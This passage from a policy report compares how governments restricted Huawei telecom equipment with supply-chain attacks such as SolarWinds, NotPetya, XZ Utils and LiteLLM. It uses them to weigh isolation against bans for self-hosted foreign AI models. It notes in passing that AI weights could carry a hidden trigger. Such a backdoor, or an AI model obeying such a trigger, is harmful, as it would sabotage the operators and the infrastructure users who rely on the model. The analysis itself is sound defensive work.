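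Ministers went further on 14 July, when they announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, as IT World Canada reported, and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC's published analysis gives strong reasons for stopping purchases but no comparable case for removing equipment that the Centre had already examined.

### From advice to law

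Before the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the UK Government had only given operators advice, and it acknowledged in its impact paper, *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, that they could ignore that advice. The Act lets ministers designate a vendor and direct operators to limit or remove its products. An operator that disobeys faces a fine of up to 10% of its turnover.

In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. The directions banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately and confirmed the 2027 deadline for removing existing equipment. They also required operators to remove Huawei from the network core by the end of 2023 and capped its share of full-fibre networks at 35% from 31 October 2025. BT missed the core deadline. As of December 2026, operators have just over a year left to meet the 5G deadline.

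Most of the costs on record are forecasts. In July 2020 ministers told Parliament that the year's restrictions would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. BT had estimated that meeting the January cap would cost it £500 million, and in July it said the same sum would cover full removal. If that estimate was right, keeping Huawei under the cap would have saved BT little compared with removing it from 5G over seven years. A long deadline lets an operator replace much of the equipment when it would have upgraded anyway.

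The same Act gave legal force to a form of channel isolation that applies to every supplier. Regulations and a Code of Practice followed in 2022, and the Code sets detailed rules for "third-party administrators", the outside companies that run or repair parts of a network remotely. The operator has to decide what each outside account may do, place its own security controls at the boundary between the two networks, and keep records of what outsiders do. A supplier should have no routine direct access to equipment. A company that administers several networks must keep them apart, so that an attacker who compromises one cannot use the administrator to reach the others. The regulations also forbid operators to let anyone in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access network-monitoring tools.

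An operator that departs from the Code must be able to explain why to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government published its response on a planned revision of the Code on 3 June 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*). Ofcom recently opened an investigation into the telecoms company Daisy over missing security reviews, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly*.

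### Whether the failure was technical or political

Inspection failed for technical reasons, before the political shift against Huawei. The Board downgraded its assurance in July 2018, almost a year before the first US sanctions. This matters for proposals to manage foreign AI through inspection, because conditions in Banbury were about as favourable as inspectors can expect. The inspectors there had the source code, a cooperative supplier and the backing of an intelligence agency, but after eight years they still could not routinely confirm what was running in British networks.

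The limits on access have a better record. The NCSC reported in 2020 that most operators' network designs made it hard for an attacker to communicate with equipment not meant to face the public. It also said that, to its knowledge, nobody had exploited that year's set of flaws in Britain. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since nobody knows whether a capable state tried. Isolation can't fully protect the customer-facing broadband equipment in which the Centre found flaws, because that equipment has to accept traffic from customers, much as the electricity operator's assistant has to accept fault reports.

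Britain abandoned the January compromise because the American campaign to damage Huawei, though political, had a technical effect on the British arrangements. Without the May 2020 US rule, the NCSC would probably have kept its 35% cap, although the Board had already warned that new Huawei products would be hard to manage. The order to remove equipment that had already been examined owed more to politics. Ministers faced American pressure and a rebellion among their own members of Parliament, and their technical advisers had not published a case for removal.

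A self-hosted AI model would avoid some of the problems Britain had with Huawei equipment. The operator runs the same weights file it tested, so it doesn't need to check that the deployed software matches the reviewed source code. Weights don't wear out or need spare parts, and sanctions on the developer would not invalidate what the operator had learned about its copy. However, most of the testing would have to be repeated for a new version.

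The computers that run the model are more exposed. A European operator running a Chinese model on American processors could lose its supply of replacements if the US government blocked it, however well the operator had isolated the model from China. The British experience also applies to maintenance, which an isolated operator has to arrange for itself. In 2020 the NCSC advised operators to be ready to drop at short notice the managed services through which Huawei helped run their networks day to day. It also recommended that Britain build its own capacity to maintain Huawei equipment, to deal with the rarer faults that only the manufacturer could fix.

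Somebody also has to pay for inspection. Huawei funded the Centre because British contracts were worth having, and the arrangement came under strain once those contracts were in doubt. The HCSEC Oversight Board complained in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) that a contractual matter, linked to uncertainty over the new law, had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the Centre examined. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away has no contract with the operators that use them, so it has little reason to fund a similar centre. Governments or operators would have to pay for one.

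## How Australia, the United States, Germany and the EU drew the line in telecoms

Other governments responded differently to the same equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Australia kept such suppliers out of 5G altogether. The United States paid small carriers to remove equipment they had already bought. Germany let its operators keep Huawei's radios if they replaced the software that controls them. The European Union left the decision to its members in 2020, but since January 2026 the European Commission has been trying to take back part of it.

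### Australia's search for adequate controls

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) breaks into foreign networks and defends domestic ones. In 2018 it worked with operators and vendors to find out whether Australia could protect a 5G network that had a high-risk vendor's equipment anywhere in it. ASD's head at the time said that the agency's intelligence and offensive hacking experts had led the work (Burgess, 2018, *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*). ASD then advised excluding high-risk vendors from the whole network.

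The Australian Government (2018) announced its 5G security policy on 23 August without naming a company or a country. It told carriers that they might breach their legal duty to protect 5G networks if they used vendors likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflict with Australian law. In practice this shut out Huawei and ZTE. The government said it had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risks enough.

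The reasoning depended on how 5G changes a network. In earlier generations, carriers kept the core physically and logically separate from the edge. The edge consists of the radios and other equipment that connect customers' devices to the core, and Australia had confined high-risk vendors to it. In 5G, carriers can run sensitive functions as software in a shared cloud environment and place them close to the customer, which shortens delays. An attacker who takes over edge equipment might then bypass the controls that used to protect the core. Burgess concluded that a potential threat anywhere in a 5G network would threaten the whole network.

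Simeon Gilding, a member of the ASD team, criticised Britain's compromise and described the team's work in a January 2020 article that ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reprinted in its *Editors’ picks for 2020* (2020). The team wrote pages of security measures, tested them, and found that they would not stop a capable state from getting in through a supplier. The team also imagined itself on the other side, with powers like those in China's intelligence law over a company that supplied 5G equipment. It concluded that it could do a great deal of damage without being noticed, and could deny everything if caught. By then the victim would have spent billions on the equipment and could not easily reverse course.

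Gilding explained that the hardest part of hacking is getting in. An outsider has to find flaws in particular equipment and often has to chain several together. A 5G supplier needs access throughout the network to maintain its products, so a state that can give the supplier orders can get in with almost no effort. Gilding also rejected the British model of code review, because a network is always "one update away from being owned", no matter what code inspectors have read. He saw the 35% cap as an admission that controls could not fully contain the risk.

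The claim about core and edge is weaker than the claim about access because it was partly a forecast. In late 2018 Huawei tried to rebut it with a laboratory demonstration. ASD replied, according to CommsWire (2018), that Huawei had only connected its 5G radios to an older 4G core made by Cisco, which is how most operators start. Gilding accepted that operators could stop there and use 5G only for better radios, but doubted that anyone would want to buy such a limited service. Britain's NCSC thought a carefully designed network could keep the core and edge separate. The two agencies therefore disagreed mainly about what operators would build. ASD published its conclusion but not the controls it had tried or why each one failed, so outsiders cannot check how close any of them came to working.

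Gilding also made an argument that does not depend on 5G's architecture. Encryption can protect the content of messages from whoever made the radios, but it cannot keep the radios working. Anyone who controls the radio network can switch it off, and Gilding pointed out that this was already true of 4G. If that risk justifies a ban, it justifies one for older networks too, yet the 2018 policy covered only 5G.

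Australia has since softened its wording slightly. In its guidance, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), part of the home affairs department, keeps the 2018 policy and suggests that 4G operators consider following it. But it concedes that some exposure to foreign orders "may be unavoidable", because so few companies make certain components and their supply chains cross so many borders. It also tells carriers that outsource network management to log everything the outside company does, audit it often, and be able to cut off its access without asking. Australia thus requires a form of channel isolation for the suppliers it has not banned.

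Huawei had argued that the ban would be expensive, and a study it commissioned from Oxford Economics estimated a loss of up to A$12 billion of GDP by 2035. Gilding answered that there was no independent estimate, and that a fair comparison would include the cost of the controls a government would have to impose without a ban. Such controls cost money and make a network less efficient, even if they give only partial confidence.

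### The American bill for acting late

In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment posed a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, according to a November 2026 House Homeland Security Committee report that uses the episode as a warning about Chinese AI. Congress then passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which set up a fund to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The programme is usually called "rip and replace".

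The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion, or 38%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was holding up their work. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC gave carriers with two million customers or fewer a new deadline of 8 May 2026.

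By mid-June 2026, those carriers had certified 53 of their 126 projects as complete. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) put the figure six months earlier at 13, so the full funding made a large difference. Most carriers that had not finished received extensions. The FCC had approved about $1.5 billion in claims by the end of May, less than a third of the total available.

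Money was no longer the main obstacle. Of the latest 80 progress reports, about 35% described trouble obtaining replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% mentioned worker shortages, another 15% bad weather, and 11% delays in getting permits or access to sites, including those on federal land.

Nearly fourteen years after the House committee's warning, more than half of the projects were still unfinished. A ban on buying new equipment does not affect equipment already running, and the programme pays carriers to remove that equipment but not to isolate it while they wait for crews and parts. Blocking the manufacturers' access during those years would have cost little by comparison. The American record is a good argument for deciding early, but also for isolating equipment until it can be removed whenever a government decides late.

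The FCC has also struggled to confirm that carriers did what they said. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications, which had refused inspectors access to two premises. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that a Utah provider admitted it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and paid $11,000 to settle. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that House investigators found wider gaps, with Chinese telecoms firms keeping footholds in American networks despite years of federal action. The FCC is still closing loopholes in its limits on buying equipment, and in June 2026 it moved to extend its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

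### Germany keeps the radios and replaces the controls

Germany's decision comes closest to channel isolation. On 11 July 2024 the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* announced contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators must have no critical Huawei or ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the critical functions of Huawei's and ZTE's management systems in the access network (the antennas and base stations) and the transport network (the links between the base stations and the core).

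The first obligation changed little. Huawei equipment already played hardly any role in the operators' cores, because they had started replacing it years earlier, and ZTE was absent from German networks, according to heise online's *5G networks*. But operators used Huawei's radio products across 50% to 60% of the country's 5G networks, according to estimates from Barclays and the analysts Strand Consult, cited by the telecoms consultancy Cenerva. The contracts allow that hardware to stay.

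A management system is the software an operator's engineers use to run thousands of base stations from a few offices. With it they set how each station transmits, collect alarms and performance data, install new software and restart failed equipment. The update channel, telemetry and the remote-control path therefore all pass through one product. If Huawei makes that product, hidden code in it could reach every station at once. Replacing it with another company's software removes Huawei from the most powerful position in the radio network without any work on the masts. It is also cheap, since management systems account for a tiny fraction of operators' spending on radio networks.

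But the German plan stops short of full isolation. Each base station runs its own software, which Huawei writes and patches. An independent management system lets the operator refuse outside commands and decide when to install a patch, but the operator still cannot tell what the patch contains. Inspectors in Banbury spent a decade on that problem without solving it. The contracts also cover only "critical functions" of the management systems, which leaves the rest open to dispute.

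Critics focused on the operators' continued dependence on Huawei. The connection between its radios and its management system is proprietary, so a rival's software can take over only if Huawei opens the interface and helps to make the two work together. Some in the industry expected Huawei to agree, because it would otherwise lose the radio business as well. But Cenerva said the result would hardly be a China-free zone. Operators would also have little leverage if Huawei delayed its help.

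In heise online's *Huawei ban*, Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the China research institute MERICS, called the compromise half-baked and said the ministry had made "very clear concessions" to get the operators to sign. Equipment experts in the same article replied that the law did not allow the government to exclude non-critical parts such as antennas anyway. That may explain why the ministry settled, but it does not make the settlement safer. A more constructive criticism, in heise online's *Huawei agreement*, was that the government did not use its next cybersecurity law to make all suppliers open their interfaces and separate hardware from control software. Germany could then have isolated any supplier it came to distrust. Instead, the ministry set up a discussion forum on open interfaces.

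Outsiders have little chance of learning whether Germany's arrangement works. The federal government told parliament in March 2026 that operators undergo a security audit every two years, but that the results are the operators' trade secrets (Bundesregierung, 2026). It refused to give even a classified answer about incidents involving Huawei components, saying this could reveal what its intelligence services can detect. It also said it had no information on costs. British officials, by contrast, published Huawei's failings every year.

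According to the same answer, Germany's new law no longer requires operators to notify the interior ministry before they use a new critical component. In some cases, the old requirement covered software updates. A separate rule requires critical components to be certified before their first use, but it does not mention updates, so the authorities have to decide case by case whether it applies. Germany has therefore taken control away from Huawei's management software but weakened its oversight of what Huawei sends to the base stations.

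The new law also lets the ministry prohibit critical components outside telecoms, in energy, water, transport, health, finance and several other sectors. However, it applies only to IT products that a government regulation has designated as critical, and in March 2026 no such regulation existed.

Political opinion has since moved towards exclusion. dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026) reported that security politicians called for a ban on Chinese components in critical infrastructure after a radio system fault brought the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, to a standstill in June 2026. In early November a German news report, *5G* (2026), said the interior ministry was preparing tighter limits on Chinese technology in mobile networks. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), the telecoms regulator plans a catalogue that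 would classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, which could force Huawei out of the radio network too.

If that happens, Germany will have dropped its experiment three years before the deadline, and nobody will know whether an independent management system could have contained Huawei's radios. Operators will also have paid for new software to control hardware they then have to scrap. Isolation saves money only if the government keeps accepting it for most of the equipment's life.

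### The EU's attempt at a common rule

In January 2020 the EU's member states and the Commission agreed on a "5G toolbox", which advised governments to assess the risk of each supplier, keep high-risk ones out of the most sensitive parts of the network, and make sure operators did not depend on a single company. The recommendations were not binding, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. In June 2023 the Commission found that only ten of the 27 member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers.

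Governments that followed the toolbox could still reach very different outcomes. The German government told parliament that the recommendations had informed its assessment of Huawei and that it had written them into national law. German operators still had Huawei radios in more than half of their 5G networks.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to make such restrictions compulsory. The revision would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and, after a risk assessment, restrict their products in 18 critical sectors, including energy and water. Mobile operators would have to remove key components from listed suppliers within three years of the list being published. That would be much stricter than the German contracts, which set no date for removing radios.

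The proposal had not become law by late November 2026. In September, seventeen telecoms chief executives had asked the EU for relief from the Huawei rules and for looser merger rules, according to heise online's *Kontrollverlust bei Kommunikationsnetzen* (2026). Later that month, IT-Times' *Deutsche Telekom* (2026) reported that stock analysts thought Deutsche Telekom could benefit if the timetable were softened. On 21 November, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that Deutsche Telekom was urging the German government to resist the plan. The operators obviously want to keep equipment they have paid for, but the American experience suggests that three years would be tight.

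The argument has been mainly about radios, but the revised Act could also cover AI models. The existing Act, from 2019, defines an "ICT product" as an element or group of elements of a network or information system. A model that sorts fault reports on an electricity operator's server would seem to fit. If the final text keeps a definition that broad, the EU could restrict a Chinese model without passing another law, although it would first have to assess the risk and decide that the model's role was sensitive enough. Germany's new law would likewise treat an AI model as a critical component only if a regulation designated it as one, so neither text bans Chinese AI today.

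### From base stations to model weights

Governments that apply their telecoms experience to AI will find that some of it transfers badly. A base station and a file of weights differ in ways that affect both bans and isolation:

| | Base station | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One physical object at each site | Any number of identical files |
| Finding it | Purchase records and site visits, if the records are good | Difficult once someone has renamed or retrained it, or built it into another product |
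| Removing it | Crews, permits and new hardware | Deleting a file, then rebuilding and retesting what relied on it |
| Upkeep | Patches, spare parts and support from the manufacturer | None needed from the developer to keep the same version running |
| Control software | Usually the manufacturer's own | The operator's choice |

An AI model is much easier to remove than telecom equipment. An operator can delete it without waiting for good weather, permits or deliveries of radio equipment, and the servers can stay where they are. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing a model can take months of work, which is plausible for an operator that has adapted the model to its own records and must test a new one. Rural carriers, however, have needed years to replace their equipment. The high cost of removing equipment was the best argument for letting British and German operators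 keep theirs, but cost is a weaker argument for keeping a foreign model.

A ban on foreign AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on telecoms equipment, though perhaps not by as much as the committee suggests. It argues that tracing a model's derivatives is far more difficult than locating a piece of equipment, and the spread of Qwen derivatives under other names supports this. But the provider in Utah lost track of equipment it was being paid to destroy. For AI, a regulator would have to rely even more on what operators and their contractors declare.

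The ease of copying weights also makes it hard to limit damage as Britain did, by capping one supplier's share. A government can count Huawei's base stations, but it cannot easily cap the share of electricity operators that depend on one family of weights when some of them don't know which weights are inside the products they buy. A defect or hidden trigger in the shared weights could then affect many operators at once. Because the copies are identical, though, a fault found by one operator is also a warning to the others.

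Isolation looks more promising for AI than it did for telecoms. Gilding argued against controls on the grounds that a supplier has to be inside the network to maintain its equipment. That remains a strong objection to hosted models and supplier-managed installations, but a self-hosted model can keep running without its developer. The German interface problem also disappears, because operators can already run open weights with other companies' software. A European operator that installs a Chinese model this way starts from a better position than Deutsche Telekom is supposed to reach in 2029.

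The distinction between core and edge also applies to AI. An assistant that only advises an engineer is at the edge of an electricity operator's system, while one that can send switching commands is at the core. Australia worried that sensitive functions would move outwards to equipment approved for less sensitive work. A change to an AI model's permissions can cause the same problem in an afternoon, so a rule that permits a foreign model at the edge has to specify who may change what the model is connected to.

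## Attacks and failures that arrived through trusted updates

No government in the dispute over Huawei has published a case in which the company attacked a customer through an update. But attackers have reached thousands of organisations through the updates and management systems of other suppliers, and most of those suppliers did not know. Investigators have worked out how these attacks began and what the malicious code needed afterwards, so we can tell which attacks channel isolation would have stopped.

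### Tampered updates that needed a connection out

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that network engineers use to monitor their equipment. Russian spies were inside the company's systems by January 2019. That October they tested whether they could insert code into Orion, and the versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained their backdoor. They had tampered with the build process, so the backdoor appeared only in the compiled program, and SolarWinds found that its stored source code had not been modified. The company's own systems then signed the compiled program and put it on its update site.

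FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) revealed the attack in December, about nine months after the first tampered release. The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, so a customer that tested the update in a laboratory for a week would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor then contacted the attackers, disguising the traffic as Orion's ordinary telemetry. At least one tampered file was labelled a hotfix, a small, urgent correction that even a cautious operator installs.

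Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an affected version, but the company estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. CyberScoop reports that the wider campaign, which also used other companies' software, hit at least nine US federal agencies and about 100 private companies. The attackers mainly wanted email and other sensitive data.

The SolarWinds attack is the best evidence for isolation. SolarWinds says the backdoor could not have affected customers whose Orion servers had no internet access. The company has an interest in a low victim count, but CISA, the US cyber defence agency, agrees on this point. CISA (2021) told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, and that it had seen this happen on some networks. Official guidance already recommended blocking traffic by default, and SolarWinds' chief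 executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers. Many victims could therefore have protected themselves with a firewall rule. CISA cautioned that the measure does not work against every intrusion and that some agencies may be unable to adopt it.

3CX, which makes phone software for businesses, had more than 600,000 customers when attackers compromised it. The attack began in April 2022, when a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of X_Trader, a trading program that another company had discontinued in 2020 but still offered for download. As Krebs on Security recounts, North Korean attackers used the employee's login to enter 3CX's network and eventually took over the systems that built its Windows and macOS programs. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), they had access for nearly a year before the attack came to light on 29 March 2023.

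The tampered 3CX software could have reached a huge number of companies, but the attackers pursued only a handful of cryptocurrency firms, according to Kaspersky researchers cited in Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023). The Hacker News (2023) explained that the malware found its next stage through files on GitHub. A firewall that allowed only approved destinations would have stopped it, unless GitHub was approved.

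### NotPetya and the supplier's own server

Approving the supplier's server can be enough to let an attacker in. In 2017 many Ukrainian companies used a domestic program called M.E.Doc to keep their accounts and file taxes. From April, attackers hid a backdoor in several of its updates. It collected passwords and the official number that identifies each Ukrainian company, then sent them to M.E.Doc's own server inside the program's regular checks for new versions. SecurityWeek pointed out that this produced no abnormal traffic. The attackers were using the update channel for telemetry and remote control as well.

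On 27 June the attackers used this access to release NotPetya. They demanded $300 to unlock a computer's files, but ESET (2017) concluded that they wanted to cause damage and had made recovery very unlikely. Gofman (2017), a Microsoft researcher, described how the malware then spread by itself inside company networks. According to ESET, it also reached other countries through private network links between M.E.Doc's users and their business partners. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild most of its computer systems, and the White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

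Delaying updates by 30 days would not have been reliable protection, because tampered updates had been going out for ten weeks before the attack. A company could have cut off all of M.E.Doc's network access and installed its updates by hand, which would have kept commands from reaching the backdoor. But the company could no longer have filed its taxes online, and NotPetya might still have arrived from an infected partner. Isolating the accounting computer from the rest of the network would have been less disruptive and prevented most of the damage.

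### Management systems turned against their users

Two other attacks did not depend on a tampered release from the supplier. IT contractors use Kaseya's VSA software to administer their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, a criminal group called REvil exploited unknown flaws in VSA servers and used the product's standard functions to send malicious updates, which installed ransomware on the computers those servers managed. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had modified its code, according to the incident report quoted by TechTarget.

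Kaseya (2021) shut down access within an hour of the first warnings and counted only about 50 breached customers out of more than 35,000. But many of its customers are contractors, so the attack also hit 800 to 1,500 of the businesses they served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because a contractor's system had disabled its tills.

The flaws were in the version of VSA that customers ran on their own servers. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* reports no evidence that the attack compromised any customer of the hosted version. Running software on one's own servers therefore does not isolate it if anyone on the internet can reach its login page.

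Attackers struck Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. They got in through a misconfigured remote-access VPN device and moved to the part of the network that controls customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Large numbers of modems across Europe disconnected within about 45 minutes, and Viasat later shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had used its update process. In Germany, operators lost remote access to some 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to reports listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

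A delay or a signature check would have made no difference in either case, because the commands came from a system that the machines had been set up to accept commands from. Limiting how many machines one command could reach would have reduced the damage, but an attacker who controls the management system could remove a limit stored there, so the limit would have to be on the devices or in a separate system. Germany's plan to put Huawei's base stations under another company's management software has the same weakness.

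### The XZ Utils maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor called "Jia Tan" began sending harmless improvements in late 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to hand over responsibility, and by early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

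Andres Freund, an engineer testing an unfinished version of Debian, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. He found the backdoor on 28 March, when it had reached only development and test versions of Linux. It caused no known damage.

XZ is the closest of these cases to an attack by a hostile supplier, because the attacker had legitimate control of the releases. Liguori (2024), in *Re*, warned that the attacker also had the signing key, so a valid signature did not prove that a release was safe. Refusing remote logins from outside would have helped, but blocking outgoing traffic would not, because the backdoor waited for the attacker to connect.

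Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code. Comparing the two would have shown the difference, but it might not have raised an alarm because release files normally contain extra material.

The backdoor had been publicly available for 33 days when Freund found it, so an operator that waited 30 days before installing updates could have installed it three days before the discovery. The stable versions of Linux that most companies use escaped because they adopt new releases much more slowly. They also benefited from Freund's curiosity about a small slowdown.

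### Attacks on the software around AI models

Hijacked updates from commercial vendors are still rare. *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's review of recent attacks (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), found only a handful in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage against a few targets. In one, from June to December 2025, attackers controlled servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++.

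Open-source packages are ready-made components that programmers download, and the number reported as malicious rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. In March 2026 North Korean attackers tampered with axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week. The malicious versions were removed within three hours, but Google helped affected customers in 13 countries.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package widely used with AI models, twice in 2026. LiteLLM lets an application use more than 100 AI services through one interface, and often stores the access keys for all of them. An electricity operator could use it to connect its fault-report application to a model on its own servers.

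The March attack started with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this exposed a credential for publishing to PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, and that the attackers used it to release versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) says these versions were available for 40 minutes, while other accounts say two to three hours. The security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations were exposed, but the attackers may not have stolen data from all of them.

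LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the second attack. On 21 October, attackers used the new process to publish a malicious release. They started with an access key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that staff removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. The attackers used the key to obtain further credentials that let them both submit and approve the release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). LiteLLM's official system then built, signed and published it.

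The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, though nobody knows how many systems installed it. Within four and a half hours of publication, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Customers who got LiteLLM from its separate registry for businesses were unaffected.

Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, observed that the incident "involved no model at all". An operator that had isolated a Chinese model could still have let the attackers in through the American package installed alongside it. Waiting one day before installing new versions would have prevented both attacks. Blocking outgoing connections would have kept stolen keys from leaving, and a fully isolated server would hold few keys to cloud services.

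### The faulty CrowdStrike update

A mistake can do as much damage as an attack if it reaches every machine at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, regularly sends its Falcon software small settings files that describe new hacking techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

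CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. A staged rollout, in which a few machines receive an update before the rest, would have exposed the fault within minutes. Many customers thought they had taken this precaution by setting Falcon to stay one or two versions behind, but that delay applied only to the program, not to its configuration files. An AI system has similar files, such as the model's instructions and its safety filters, so a rule that delays only new weights would leave the operator just as exposed.

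### Stuxnet and the limits of an air gap

An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, would have stopped many of these attacks, but not Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The attackers first infected Iranian companies that worked with industrial control systems, and the malware then reached the plant, probably on memory sticks or contractors' laptops.

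Stuxnet carried all the code it needed for its attack and did nothing harmful unless it found the right arrangement of Siemens controllers. At Natanz it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Its drivers were validly signed with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. It had been spreading for at least a year when a Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010.

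The air gap still made the attack much harder, because the attackers had to learn the plant's exact layout in advance and could not easily correct a mistake once the malware was inside. Few groups could carry out such an attack. But an attacker who trains harmful behaviour into an AI model avoids much of this difficulty, since the operator itself carries the weights across the air gap.

### Which defences would have worked

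The table gives a judgment on how each defence, used alone, would have performed.

| Incident | Blocking outgoing traffic | 30-day delay | Staged rollout | Signature check | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Only if the block covered M.E.Doc's own server | Not reliably | No | Doubtful | Yes, but no online tax filing |
| SolarWinds | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kaseya | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, but no remote support |
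| Viasat | No | No | Partly | No | Impossible for an internet modem |
| 3CX | Yes, unless GitHub was allowed | Probably | No | No | Yes, but no outside calls |
| XZ Utils | No | Three days too short | Yes, in effect | No | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, against the theft | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Only by blocking updates too | Yes, if it covered settings files | Yes | No | Yes, if staff tested updates first |
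| Stuxnet | No | No | No | No | No |

Signature checks did badly because a signature proves only that someone with the right key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A file altered before signing still passes. SANS, a security training organisation, did not think anyone had stolen SolarWinds' certificate, and the attackers did not need to steal it. Signatures are still worth checking because this can catch an attacker who controls only the download server, as in the Notepad++ case. SolarWinds now also builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way to avoid detection.

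Blocking outgoing traffic works well against attackers who want to steal data or explore a network, but poorly against those who only want to cause damage. NotPetya needed a command from the attackers to start but then spread without further instructions, and Stuxnet needed no command at all. An electricity operator has more reason than most companies to fear sabotage, so it can't rely on a firewall alone.

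A ban based on nationality would have prevented few of these incidents. SolarWinds, Kaseya, Viasat, LiteLLM and CrowdStrike are American, and nobody knows Jia Tan's nationality. Ukraine had sanctioned 1C, the Russian maker of a popular accounting program, six weeks before NotPetya arrived through a Ukrainian one.

These cases show that approved suppliers need isolating too, but they do not show that such bans are useless. The attackers spent months breaking into SolarWinds and 3CX. A state with authority over the supplier could skip that work, as Gilding argued about 5G. Such an attack would also leave fewer traces, so investigators would be less likely to discover it.

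### How fast attackers exploit known flaws

Delaying security fixes has become more dangerous because attackers now exploit known flaws much faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The security company VulnCheck found that, of the flaws newly reported as exploited in the first half of 2025, about a third had been exploited on or before the day they became public. Both figures predate the three-day deadline for fixing the most serious flaws that the US cyber defence agency introduced in June 2026.

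With only five days' warning, waiting 30 days to install an update is reckless for any machine that outsiders can reach. But no patching schedule helps against a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, as in the Kaseya attack, and the only defense then is to keep attackers from reaching the machine.

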